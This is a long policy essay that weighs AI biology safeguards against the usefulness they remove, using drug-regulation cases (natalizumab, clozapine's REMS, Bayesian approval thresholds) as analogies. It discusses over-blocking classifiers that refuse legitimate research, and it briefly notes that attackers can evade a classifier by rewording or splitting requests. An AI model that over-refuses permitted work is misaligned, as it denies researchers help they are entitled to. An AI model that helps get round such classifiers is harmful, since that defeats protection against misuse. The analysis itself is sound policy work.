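The argument is sound, and it matters for biology because an epidemic, unlike most attacks, can keep growing. In the scenario with AI help, Righetti estimates an average of 14,000 deaths a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. If AI also helped attackers discover new viruses, the top of the range would be close to a million.

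A guess about how likely extreme death tolls are can easily decide the calculation. Suppose that one in 10,000 human-caused epidemics kills 100 million people and the rest kill 100,000 each. The rare case raises the average death toll by only a tenth. If it is one in 100 instead, the average is 11 times what it would be without the rare case, and so is the loss of useful work that a safeguard can justify. No trial or historical record can show which frequency is right. Somebody who wants a stricter rule can always assume that extreme death tolls are slightly more likely, and with no limit on that assumption, the argument would justify blocking all help with biology.

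Past forecasts give little reason to trust anyone's estimates of the most extreme outcomes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts experts' long-range forecasts of engineered pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, into yearly risks. The experts expected the risk to nearly double after 2030, rising by 0.17 percentage points, which implies that it started at about 0.2%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 0.3% for any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Both estimates can be right only if about two thirds of the epidemics that pass 100,000 deaths go on to kill at least 80 million people.

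Anthropic acknowledges that its staff disagree about the size of the risk, and even about whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully. Treating the risk of extreme harm as zero would also be an unchecked guess. Anyone who counts extreme harms should also count extreme benefits, such as the chance that a blocked researcher would have helped stop a natural pandemic, and should state in advance what evidence would change the estimate. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents what evidence would change theirs. If a repeat of the novice trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the respondents' median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. The respondents expected a much smaller effect, with about 7% of the AI group succeeding in a 2026 trial.

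## Two risky medicines: natalizumab withdrawn and returned, clozapine's controls lifted

Forecasts of AI-assisted attacks differ so much that they can be used to justify very strict safeguards or hardly any. Drug regulators face a similar trade-off with better data, because they can count the people a medicine harms. The comparison is limited, since patients agree to take a medicine and the victims of an epidemic don't agree to the risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let one dangerous medicine, natalizumab, back onto the market and lifted the strictest controls on another, clozapine. In both cases it treated the loss of a useful drug as a harm to patients.

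### An infection that the trials missed

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system attacks the coating of nerves in the brain and spinal cord. *MRI outcomes in a placebo-controlled trial of natalizumab in relapsing MS* (2007) reports that in a two-year trial with 942 patients, the drug cut relapses by 68% and the progression of lasting disability by 42% compared with a placebo.

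The FDA approved natalizumab on November 23, 2004. By then about 1,100 MS patients had taken it for a year or more, according to Jones and Katz, in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a presentation from the FDA's neurology division. None had developed PML, a rare brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. Within weeks of approval, the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, reported two cases, both in trial patients who had taken the drug for more than two years. One died. The company suspended sales in February 2005. Shortly afterwards, a third case, also fatal, was identified in a patient with Crohn's disease (FDA, 2006).

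A trial of that size can easily miss such a danger. If one patient in 1,000 gets PML, a group of 1,100 has about a one in three chance of including no cases.

Researchers then examined 3,116 people who had taken natalizumab in trials. An expert committee reviewed 44 of them for possible PML and confirmed only the three known cases. NIH's *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006) put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 for patients treated for an average of 17.9 months, but nobody yet knew the risk of longer treatment.

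### Patients ask for the drug back

At that rate, keeping natalizumab off the market denied it to 1,000 patients for each case of PML avoided. Suppose that 200 of those 1,000 (an invented figure) would become permanently more disabled within two years on a placebo. A 42% reduction would spare 84 of them. The suspension would be worthwhile only if one case of PML were worse than 84 people becoming more disabled, even before counting their extra relapses. The true loss was smaller because patients could take other drugs, but those were only about half as effective at preventing relapses.

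The FDA put the question to an advisory committee in March 2006. BioWorld reported three hours of public testimony, mostly from patients and relatives who wanted the drug back. Barbara Crooks, who needed two canes or a wheelchair to get around, told the committee that "life is all about trade-offs". Pamela Clark, herself a patient, said that patients understood the risks of experimental drugs but "also understand the risks of doing nothing".

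The family of Anita Smith, who died at 46 after 37 doses, disagreed. *FDA Takes Another Look at MS Drug* (Los Angeles Times, 2006) reports that they described her MS as so mild that she could climb stairs and carry laundry, and said nobody had told them the drug could kill her. Her case is compatible with Crooks's, because the same 1 in 1,000 risk can be well worth taking for someone losing the ability to walk and far too high for someone with few symptoms.

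The committee voted 12–0 for the drug's return, though its chairman, Karl Kieburtz, expected more deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Backs Biogen Drug* (2006) also reports that members voted 7–5 against limiting natalizumab to patients whom other drugs had failed, preferring to leave that choice to doctors and patients. The FDA was a little stricter. When it allowed sales to resume on June 5, 2006, it said the drug was meant for people who had not responded adequately to other treatments or could not tolerate them.

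Natalizumab returned to the market under a program called TOUCH. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* explains that only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centers could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it. Before each monthly infusion, staff went through a checklist with the patient. If any answer suggested a problem, they had to get the doctor's specific permission before giving the infusion. If a center failed to return the checklist, the company generally sent no more of the drug for that patient.

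Jones and Katz end their presentation by asking, "Does it really help?" The checklist could catch an infection early, but it could not prevent one, and PML had no known treatment. TOUCH's clearest benefit was that it enrolled every US patient, so the FDA knew how many people had taken the drug as well as how many had fallen ill. Follow-up showed that the risk rose after two years of treatment and was higher in people who had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system.

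### A blood test that separates patients by risk

In 2006 the FDA told patients that no one could predict who would get PML. The JC virus causes the infection, and many people carry it without symptoms, so researchers looked for antibodies that show whether a patient has been exposed to the virus. The FDA cleared a test for these antibodies on January 20, 2012.

The test separated patients very well. In *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (2012), a study funded by the drug's makers, all 54 PML patients who had given blood before their diagnosis had the antibodies. The table uses that study's estimate for patients without antibodies and the FDA (2012) estimates for those with them. The last column shows how many patients would have to go without natalizumab to avoid one case.

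| Patients | PML cases per 1,000 | Patients denied the drug per case avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All, as estimated in 2006 | about 1 | about 1,000 |
| No antibodies | 0.09 or fewer | at least 11,000 |
| Antibodies, first two years, no earlier immunosuppressants | under 1 | over 1,000 |
| Antibodies, first two years, earlier immunosuppressants | 2 | 500 |
| Antibodies, years three and four, no earlier immunosuppressants | 4 | 250 |
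| Antibodies, years three and four, earlier immunosuppressants | 11 | about 90 |

Someone who thought one case of PML was as bad as 2,000 patients losing natalizumab would have kept it off the market in 2006. After 2012, the same person should have allowed it for patients without JC virus antibodies. The risk estimate for this group is uncertain, but even at the top of its plausible range, preventing one case would mean withholding the drug from about 2,100 patients. Better identification of high-risk patients made it possible to avoid most of the hazard without first settling how bad PML is compared with untreated MS.

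Doctors can now also measure a patient's antibody level, reported as an index. Combining several studies gives a rough estimate of the effect of different cut-offs. Of 525 treated patients described in *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025), 22% started with an index above 1.5 and 27% with one above 0.9. *Natalizumab-treated patients at high risk for PML persistently excrete JC polyomavirus* reports that 84% of PML cases occurred in patients above 1.5 and 96% in patients above 0.9. Withholding the drug from about a quarter of patients might therefore avoid nearly all cases. As with a classifier, catching the last few cases means excluding far more people for each one caught. To cover the last 4%, doctors would have to withhold the drug from everyone with antibodies, or about 55% of patients by the FDA's assumption.

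The test has a false-negative rate of 2.5%, according to Glenn and colleagues, and in one study 10.9% of patients who started without antibodies developed them during treatment. A single test at the start is therefore not enough, and experts recommend repeating it about every six months.

It is less clear how far the test reduced PML in practice. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy Incidence and Risk Stratification Among Natalizumab Users* (2020) reports that incidence among users in France rose by 45.3% a year before 2013, then fell by 23.0% a year until 2016. That timing fits wider use of the test but doesn't prove that the test caused the fall. Biogen's worldwide figures showed only a modest drop in nearly four years of testing, though they pool all cases since the drug came to market and so would be slow to show a recent improvement. But by February 2024 the overall rate had reached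 3.43 cases per 1,000 patients, up from 2.1 in 2012. Longer treatment probably explains part of the increase, and some patients with antibodies have kept taking the drug.

The case for accepting that risk is weaker than it was in 2006. Glenn and colleagues note that ocrelizumab, a newer drug, has similar benefits and a PML risk orders of magnitude lower. A patient who can't have natalizumab now loses much less, just as a user loses less from a blocked request if the fallback model is nearly as good.

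### What US law requires of a restriction

The FDA now attaches special conditions to risky medicines under a law on Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies, or REMS. A REMS may involve only a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The strictest conditions, which the law calls "elements to assure safe use", can require special training for doctors, certified pharmacies, a patient register, or a laboratory result before each supply.

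The FDA may impose those strict conditions only on an effective drug that it would otherwise have to refuse or withdraw. If the drug is already on the market without them, the agency must also find that milder measures are not enough. Under the law, a restriction is therefore a way to give patients a drug they couldn't otherwise have.

U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* then sets a test for the burden. The conditions must be "commensurate with the specific serious risk" on the drug's label. Considering that risk, they must "not be unduly burdensome on patient access to the drug". The FDA has to pay particular attention to three groups:

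- patients with serious or life-threatening diseases
- patients who have difficulty reaching care, for example in rural areas
- patients with functional limitations

It must also limit the burden on doctors and pharmacies as far as is practical, for instance by using the same rules for drugs with similar risks. Within 30 days of imposing a condition, it must explain publicly how the condition will reduce the danger. A company may not use the conditions to keep generic competitors off the market, which is a sensible precaution.

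The law doesn't define "unduly", so it sets no numerical limit on how much access can be lost for a given reduction in risk. But it does prevent the agency from considering only the danger. A rule that slightly reduced the risk of a side effect, even a potentially fatal one, but kept thousands of seriously ill people from treatment would be hard to defend under this test.

Every REMS must also include a timetable for review. The manufacturer must assess the strategy by 18 months, by three years and in the seventh year after approval, and report whether each part is meeting its goal. After three years, the FDA can end the assessments if it finds the risks are under control. The agency must seek the views of patients, doctors and pharmacists, periodically evaluate the strict conditions, and modify them where appropriate. The manufacturer can propose removing a condition at any time, and the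 FDA normally has 180 days to decide.

### Clozapine: no blood test, no drug

Clozapine treats schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control, and it reduces suicidal behavior in people with schizophrenia or a related disorder. It can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous fall in the white blood cells that fight infection, so the FDA restricted its distribution from the time it approved the drug in 1989. From 2015, all versions of the drug shared a single REMS.

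In effect, patients could not get clozapine without a blood test. HealthDay's *FDA Makes Access to Clozapine Easier for Patients With Schizophrenia* (2025) explains that they had tests weekly at first, then every two weeks, then monthly. The results went into a database, and a pharmacist had to check them before dispensing the drug. A hospital pharmacy could give a patient going home no more than seven days' supply. A missed appointment or a delayed result could interrupt treatment for someone with a severe mental illness.

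The number of people who lost treatment this way is hard to estimate. In a correction to a briefing document, the FDA (2024) reported that 64,208 patients got clozapine through exceptions for cases that did not meet every condition. Without these exceptions, the patients would have had their treatment interrupted or delayed, so the figure shows how many people the rule would have harmed if pharmacists had applied it rigidly. It doesn't include patients whose doctors avoided prescribing clozapine because of the paperwork.

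Those patients may have been the larger loss. In November 2024, two FDA advisory committees met jointly to review the program. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) record that many members thought the requirements discouraged community doctors from prescribing clozapine. Several also worried that the program made doctors concentrate on neutropenia and overlook clozapine's other dangers, including inflammation of the heart muscle.

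In separate 14–1 votes, the committees found that neither the pharmacy check nor the required training was necessary for safe use. Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist on the panel, called for monitoring without "a punitive and technocratic approach", according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Panel Votes 14-1 Against Clozapine* (2024). Most members expected doctors to keep ordering blood tests without the REMS, as they do for other dangerous drugs. Some thought a few tests would be missed but preferred that to leaving patients untreated.

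Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pharmacy check prevents one death a year from infection but leads 200 other patients to go without clozapine. If more than one of those 200 dies as a result, for example by suicide, the check causes more deaths than it prevents. The check's benefit is only what it adds to the testing doctors would do anyway, which may be far less than the benefit of testing itself.

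### The decision to end the REMS

On February 24, 2025, the FDA told doctors, pharmacies and patients that it no longer expected them to take part in the program. It formally removed the REMS on June 13. In its August announcement, the FDA (2025) says it reviewed 20 years of data on neutropenia, doctors' knowledge and blood testing. Clozapine still carried a risk of neutropenia, which was greatest in the first months of treatment and never reached zero. But doctors understood the risk better than in 1989, and the agency concluded that a prominent warning and a new patient guide were enough. It still recommends the same blood tests.

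Walter Dunn, the only committee member to vote for keeping the requirements, had proposed limiting them to the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest. Dunn's support depended on a simpler system and on letting pharmacies make exceptions for patients who faced an absolute barrier to care. Dunn's proposal is the best objection to full removal, because it would have kept the check when it was most likely to save a life. Its weakness is that it would also have kept the paperwork when a doctor decides whether to start the drug.

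The studies of prescribers' knowledge did not cover nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and some committee members were less sure that these groups understood the risk. The American Society of Clinical Psychopharmacology pointed out that pharmacies can now dispense clozapine without knowing a patient's blood count, and that doctors can now decide according to each patient's welfare. Whether the FDA was right depends on how infections and prescribing change after 2025, and the agency could restore some controls if deaths rose.

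### Applying these practices to AI safeguards

No law requires Anthropic to show that its biology block is no broader than the danger requires. Under a test like the one for medicines, the company would have to name the specific risk and explain how each blocked subject relates to it. A block on questions about natural selection in giraffes would clearly fail. Because medicines law also requires attention to particular groups, Anthropic couldn't rely on averages such as "95% of sessions" and would have to report the loss separately for virologists, for drug designers, and for researchers whose institutions can't help them through vetting.

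Anthropic narrowed the block after eight weeks, much faster than any drug review, but it chose the timing and the evidence itself. A timetable set at launch would make reviews harder to postpone. The 18 months allowed for medicines would be far too long, since open-weight models catch up much sooner. Developers could collect the evidence from the first day, as TOUCH did. For example, they could run a narrower classifier in the background and have experts examine requests that only the broad one blocks.

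Even a legal duty to review restrictions doesn't guarantee quick action. Clozapine's makers had submitted their seventh assessment report by 2024, and the FDA lifted the restrictions only after patients had lived with them for more than 35 years. One reason may be that regulators can trace a death from neutropenia to clozapine but have no such record for patients who never received it. Researchers who stop asking an AI system for help after it refuses them are equally hard to count.

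The FDA acted on evidence that the check added little safety and kept some patients from treatment, without waiting for an exact count of those patients or proof that removing the check would cause no deaths. It left the warning and the recommended blood tests in place. An AI developer could likewise drop one block while keeping its other safeguards, as Anthropic did with vulnerability searches in Fable 5.1.

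## Setting a drug approval threshold by calculation

The FDA used its judgment to decide what to do about natalizumab and clozapine, after hearings and committee votes. Some economists and statisticians argue that a regulator could calculate how much evidence to demand for each new drug by estimating how much harm a wrong decision would do.

A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work, which exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, or reject one that does, which leaves patients suffering from the disease. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors. Doctors can identify the victims of a bad drug, such as the children born with deformities in Europe after their mothers took thalidomide. But when someone dies while a useful drug awaits approval, the death is recorded as caused by the disease, and hardly anyone blames the regulator.

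### The drug lag

The thalidomide disaster helped persuade Congress to tighten US drug law in 1962, although the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. The new law required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also removed a 180-day limit on the FDA's reviews and gave the agency control over clinical testing.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what patients had lost. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as medicines from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check whether the law was responsible, Peltzman built a statistical model from pre-1962 data on prescriptions and spending on doctors. It predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without the law. Britain, which hadn't passed the law, provided another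 check. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71.

Peltzman then estimated how much the missing drugs would have been worth to patients and subtracted the money the law had stopped them from wasting on useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases. By the mid-1970s, critics were calling the slowdown a "drug lag". According to a history from the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, developing a drug cost 10 to 20 times as much in 1976 as in the early 1960s.

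An essay on the politics of such studies, also available from the Cato Institute, describes policymakers' reception of them as "exceedingly chilly". Some scepticism was reasonable. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and the prediction that it would recover came from a simple model based on 15 years of data. The estimate of net loss also leaves out safety, which Peltzman treated separately, so it does not count any deaths or injuries that stricter testing prevented. The evidence that the law reduced the supply of new drugs is much stronger than the evidence that it left patients worse off overall.

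Faster approval can be worth a lot. *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent working paper, finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### A threshold based on the cost of each error

Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that this convention came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does far less harm. They calculated a separate threshold for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States. Their method, Bayesian decision analysis, chooses the threshold and trial size with the lowest expected harm to patients. It needs four main inputs:

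- **The chance that the drug works (q).** They used 50%.
- **The harm of the disease to each patient (d).** They added deaths to years lived with disability, weighted by severity, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died from it. The scale runs from 0 for no harm to 1 for death.
- **The harm of side effects to each patient (s).** They applied the same formula to national figures on injuries from medical treatment and got 0.07 for every drug.
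- **The number of patients affected (N).**

If α is the chance that a useless drug passes and β is the chance that a good one fails, the quantity to minimise is

expected harm = (1 − q) × N × s × α + q × N × d × β + harm during the trial

A stricter threshold lowers α but raises β. A larger trial can lower both, but more participants suffer side effects if the drug is useless, and everyone with the disease waits longer for it if it works. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that each additional participant per group adds 0.004% of the total harm of rejecting a good drug, so a trial with 1,000 people in each group adds 4%.

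| Disease | US patients | Harm per patient | Best false-positive rate | Best trial size, per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 290,000 | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5.1 million | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 23.7 million | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |
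| Chronic kidney disease | 9.9 million | 0.04 | 1.1% | 2,447 |

The conventional 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases. It is too loose for the three at the bottom of the table, and for breast cancer and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. These five do less harm to the average patient and are common enough to justify large trials, in which a strict threshold still passes about 98% of good drugs. The journal version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives threshold ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

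These figures are averages over very different patients. A woman with advanced breast cancer might reasonably want a threshold closer to the one for pancreatic cancer, but the national data didn't separate advanced cases from those caught early.

### Pancreatic cancer in simple numbers

Suppose 1,000 people have pancreatic cancer and a company tests a drug with a 50% chance of working. If the FDA approves a useless drug, the harm is 1,000 × 0.07, equivalent to 70 deaths. If it rejects a good one, the harm is 1,000 × 0.71, equivalent to 710 deaths. At the conventional threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of being approved, so the expected harm from this error is 0.5 × 0.025 × 70, or about 0.9. The table repeats this calculation for four thresholds, using a trial with 1,027 people in each group. It leaves out harm during the trial, which is the same in every row.

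| False-positive rate | Good drugs rejected | Expected harm from useless drugs | Expected harm from rejecting good drugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 19% | 0.9 | 68.0 | 69 |
| 10% | 6% | 3.5 | 21.5 | 25 |
| 27.9% | 1.2% | 9.8 | 4.4 | 14 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 17.5 | 0.8 | 18 |

For pancreatic cancer, raising the threshold from 2.5% to 27.9% increases the harm from useless drugs about elevenfold but reduces total harm by four fifths. For prostate cancer, lowering it from 2.5% to 1.2% prevents the equivalent of only about 0.2 deaths per 1,000 patients. Because prostate cancer is so much more common, that adds up to the equivalent of roughly 760 deaths nationally, compared with about 1,240 for pancreatic cancer.

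Under this method, the regulator should approve the drug if, given the results, the chance that it works is greater than s/(s + d). This threshold is 0.07/0.78, or 9%, for pancreatic cancer and 0.07/0.12, or 58%, for prostate cancer. The break-even rule for blocking a single AI request has the same form.

### How much the assumptions matter

The best rate for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the inputs. Montazerhodjat and Lo report the effect of assuming a 60% chance that the drug works. The last two rows come from applying their formulas to other assumptions.

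| Assumption | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | 27.9% |
| 60% chance that the drug works | 51.2% |
| 30% chance that the drug works | about 11% |
| A successful drug relieves only a tenth of the disease's harm | about 3.6% |

A rate above 50% means the FDA would approve a drug even if patients taking it did very slightly worse than those on a placebo, so the trial would barely influence the decision.

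The most serious weakness, shown in the last row, is that Montazerhodjat and Lo count the full harm of the disease as the loss from rejecting a good drug, as if every successful drug were a cure. But they design their trials to detect quite a small improvement, an eighth of the normal variation between patients, and few new cancer drugs cure the disease. If a typical successful drug relieved a tenth of the harm, the conventional threshold would be only slightly too strict. The case for different thresholds for different diseases still holds, but 27.9% is probably much too high for most pancreatic cancer drugs.

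The chance that a drug works may also depend on the threshold, because companies choose which drugs to test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) uses a cautious estimate of $50 million for the cost of final-stage trials. If a useless drug had a 2.5% chance of approval, a company that knew it was useless would expect to profit from testing it only if approval were worth more than $2 billion. At 27.9%, approval would only need to be worth about $180 million. A looser threshold could therefore attract worse drugs. *Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) also predicts that companies would change what they test if thresholds varied, so regulators would have to keep updating their estimates.

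### Why the FDA doesn't use fixed weights

The FDA objected to this kind of calculation in *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013). Assigning numerical weights to benefits and risks requires many judgments that are "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary", and a complex model could hide them from the public. The agency also thinks such models work best for yes-or-no decisions, but it often approves a drug with conditions.

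FDA staff instead fill in a standard table, described in *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). The table has four headings: the condition, current treatment options, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. Under each, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. They finish with an overall judgment. The FDA accepts more risk and uncertainty when a disease is serious and patients have no good alternative, and less when the drug is for healthy people. It publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves.

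The objection about conditional approval is the most convincing. The model only lets the FDA approve or reject a drug, so it leaves out options like natalizumab's return under strict conditions. The objection about hidden judgments is weaker, because a regulator who refuses to write down a weight still gives some weight to each side. Montazerhodjat and Lo published their formulas, so readers can see the assumption that every successful drug is a cure and test what happens if it is wrong, which they couldn't do with a written conclusion that the benefits outweigh the risks.

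One FDA official quoted in Mezher (2017), *Quantitative Benefit-Risk Assessment*, thought formal methods could help with the agency's "most challenging regulatory decisions," and another said nobody expected them to replace judgment. The FDA went further in January 2026 with a draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, on how companies can combine earlier evidence with new trial results. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the draft offers three ways to define a successful trial, only one of which is tied to the 2.5% rate. This gives companies more flexibility about the threshold, but Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that they must justify their criteria and check in advance how the design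 would perform.

### Asking patients how much risk they would accept

Someone still has to decide how bad a side effect is compared with the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest an advisory board that includes patients, with FDA officials making the final decision. Researchers can also survey patients about the largest risk they would accept for a stated benefit.

In one such survey, 651 people with MS chose between pairs of imaginary treatments that differed in effectiveness and in the risk of serious harm. From repeated choices like these, researchers can work out how much weight people give to each feature, even if they couldn't put a number on it themselves, and calculate how far a risk would have to rise before it cancelled out a benefit. For a treatment that cut relapses from four to one and delayed disease progression from three years to five, the average patient would accept a 0.38%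 yearly risk of death or disability from PML, the brain infection linked to natalizumab.

Accepting one case of PML for every 263 patients treated for a year means regarding one case as about as bad as 263 patients going without that benefit for a year. In 2006, researchers estimated natalizumab's risk at about 0.07% a year, less than a fifth of what these patients would accept. The survey therefore supports bringing the drug back, but not giving it to everyone, because patients with JC virus antibodies and earlier immunosuppressant treatment later turned out to face a risk of roughly 0.55% a year in their third and fourth years of treatment.

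These surveys are limited because people may choose differently when the risk is real, and because an average hides a lot of disagreement. Cleveland Clinic's *A Window Into Patients' Perceptions of the Risks of Multiple Sclerosis Therapies* describes a later survey in which patients' tolerance for risk varied widely and many seemed unwilling to accept any. If a regulator banned drugs whose risk exceeded the average limit, patients willing to accept more risk would be denied treatment, whereas cautious patients could still refuse a drug that was approved.

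*Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* suggests using patients' preferences to set a trial's size and threshold, since people with a fast-moving disease may prefer a quicker, less certain answer. The FDA considers surveys of these preferences alongside other evidence, but it won't approve a drug it expects to do more harm than good overall, even if some patients want to take the risk.

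### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An MS patient who accepts a 0.38% risk takes it on personally for a personal benefit. A virologist who wants unrestricted help from an AI model would get most of the benefit, while strangers would suffer if an attacker got the same help. A biology safeguard therefore can't be set by surveying only virologists about the risk they would accept. The survey would also have to include the people at risk, most of whom would benefit only indirectly, for example from better medicines.

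Drug regulators do sometimes consider harm to people other than the patient. When the FDA assesses opioid painkillers, it counts misuse and overdose among people who were never prescribed the drug. For vaccines and drugs against infectious diseases, it considers the risk of transmission. Opioids are a much better comparison for AI misuse than natalizumab is, because both opioids and AI systems can help their intended users and also reach people who will misuse them.

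But an attacker who learns what a classifier blocks can reword the request or split it into harmless-looking parts, whereas the side effects of a drug, even an opioid, don't become more common when the FDA publishes its safety rules. Drug companies also respond to incentives, but they need years to change what they develop, while an attacker may need only minutes.

The lack of data is an even bigger problem for the calculation. Researchers could estimate natalizumab's risk by counting cases, but nobody has a comparable count of epidemics caused with AI, and even the middle half of the experts' forecasts covered a 200-fold range. Such a wide range matters because a tenfold change in one input moved the best threshold for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 3.6%.

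A drug also stays the same molecule for decades, so the results of a long trial remain useful. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block after eight weeks and released two successors within six months of its launch. If setting a safeguard threshold took years of testing, hardly anyone would still be using the model by the time the threshold was ready.

### What AI developers can still use

A developer can still state how much weight it gives each error, even if one of the weights is a guess. Outsiders could then check whether the guess was reasonable and whether the threshold followed from it, as they can with Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures. When forecasts disagree this much, the developer should publish the range of thresholds those forecasts support instead of a single best answer.

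Thresholds can also vary by use. Among the 25 diseases, the best false-positive rate ranges from 1.1% to 27.9%, because the same error harms some patients much more than others. A single 2.5% rate for all drugs doesn't account for these differences, and a single classifier threshold for all of biology would have the same weakness. A classifier could instead require strong evidence of danger before blocking a doctor's question about a laboratory result, and much weaker evidence before blocking a request to modify a virus.

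The FDA's table would be a practical way to publish the reasons. For Fable 5's biology block, Anthropic could have listed the kinds of research affected, the other models available to both scientists and attackers, the value of the lost help, and the danger that remained with the block in place. It had already published some of this, but not the classifier's miss rate, which it would have needed to include under remaining danger.

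## Rules for setting the exchange rate, tested on the cases

A developer that has published its best estimates of harm and lost benefit still needs a rule for choosing a setting. Two companies with identical estimates can make opposite choices if one thinks the harm a safeguard prevents should at least equal the benefit it removes, and the other thinks safety should take priority unless the lost benefit is extreme.

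Six rules have serious supporters, and the invented biology classifier shows how they differ. Its strict setting catches 99% of dangerous requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones, while its loose setting catches 98% and blocks 0.5%. Ten requests in a million are dangerous, and the developer considers one dangerous answer as bad as losing 5,000 harmless ones.

### A fixed loss budget

Under this rule, a developer decides in advance how much usefulness to give up, then removes as much of the hazard as possible within that limit. Sharma and colleagues did this when they chose thresholds for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers to keep false positives below fixed limits. Unlearning researchers reason similarly when they present a one-point drop on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, as a small sacrifice.

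With a budget for false positives, nobody has to estimate the chance of an epidemic. A developer can measure the false-positive rate within days, and an auditor can check it. Engineers who have used up the budget can get more safety only by building a better detector.

With a budget of 0.5% of harmless requests, a developer would choose the invented classifier's loose setting, and with 1%, the strict one. Each choice would be the same whether ten or 10,000 requests in a million were dangerous, so the developer could easily give up too much capability to remove a trivial hazard and too little to remove a grave one.

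### Equal weighing

Equal weighing applies the break-even rule and counts a dollar of expected harm the same as a dollar of lost benefit. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated their drug approval thresholds this way. With the invented classifier, it favours the loose setting, because the strict one loses 50,000 harmless answers for each extra dangerous request it stops.

One argument for this rule is that using different rates in different domains is wasteful. Suppose a developer gives up $10 of useful work per dollar of harm avoided in biology, but only $2 in cybersecurity. It could get more safety for the same total loss by slightly loosening the biology safeguard and tightening the cybersecurity one. This shows only that the rate should be the same everywhere. The argument for setting it at one to one is that a death from a disease a blocked researcher would have cured is as bad as a death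 in an attack.

The answer can only be as accurate as the estimate of harm. Defensible assumptions gave yearly values from $6.8 million to $17 billion for one company's biology safeguard.

### Catastrophe first

A developer can instead first bring the hazard below a threshold, however much capability is lost, and then look for the least damaging way to keep it there. OpenAI follows a version of this rule in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The company reports whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold and describes the safeguards in a separate report.

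Supporters can point out that a society may never recover from the worst outcomes, so later benefits can't make up for them. Under this rule, a developer also doesn't have to assign a value to lives. If the threshold is one dangerous answer per ten million requests, the hypothetical classifier has to run on its strict setting. If it is one per hundred million, neither setting is good enough and the model has to stop answering biology questions.

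Because the threshold decides so much, it matters who sets it and whether anyone ever raises it. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), for example, ministers complain that regulators' guidance sets a target of 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year for the public from nuclear sites, less than 1% of the 2.6 millisieverts that the average person in the UK receives from all sources. They argue that the target leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit. The ministers have a motive to argue this, since they want to build reactors faster, but a threshold can clearly creep downwards when nothing counts against lowering it.

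### Gross disproportion

British employers must reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained what that meant in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Under the judgment, an employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes the judgment in its guidance.

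In practice, a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost exceeds its benefit by more than some factor F. For a single AI request, the break-even rule becomes: block when

F × p × H > (1 − p) × B

Here p is again the chance that the request is harmful, H is the harm at stake, and B is the lost benefit. Equal weighing is the special case where F is 1.

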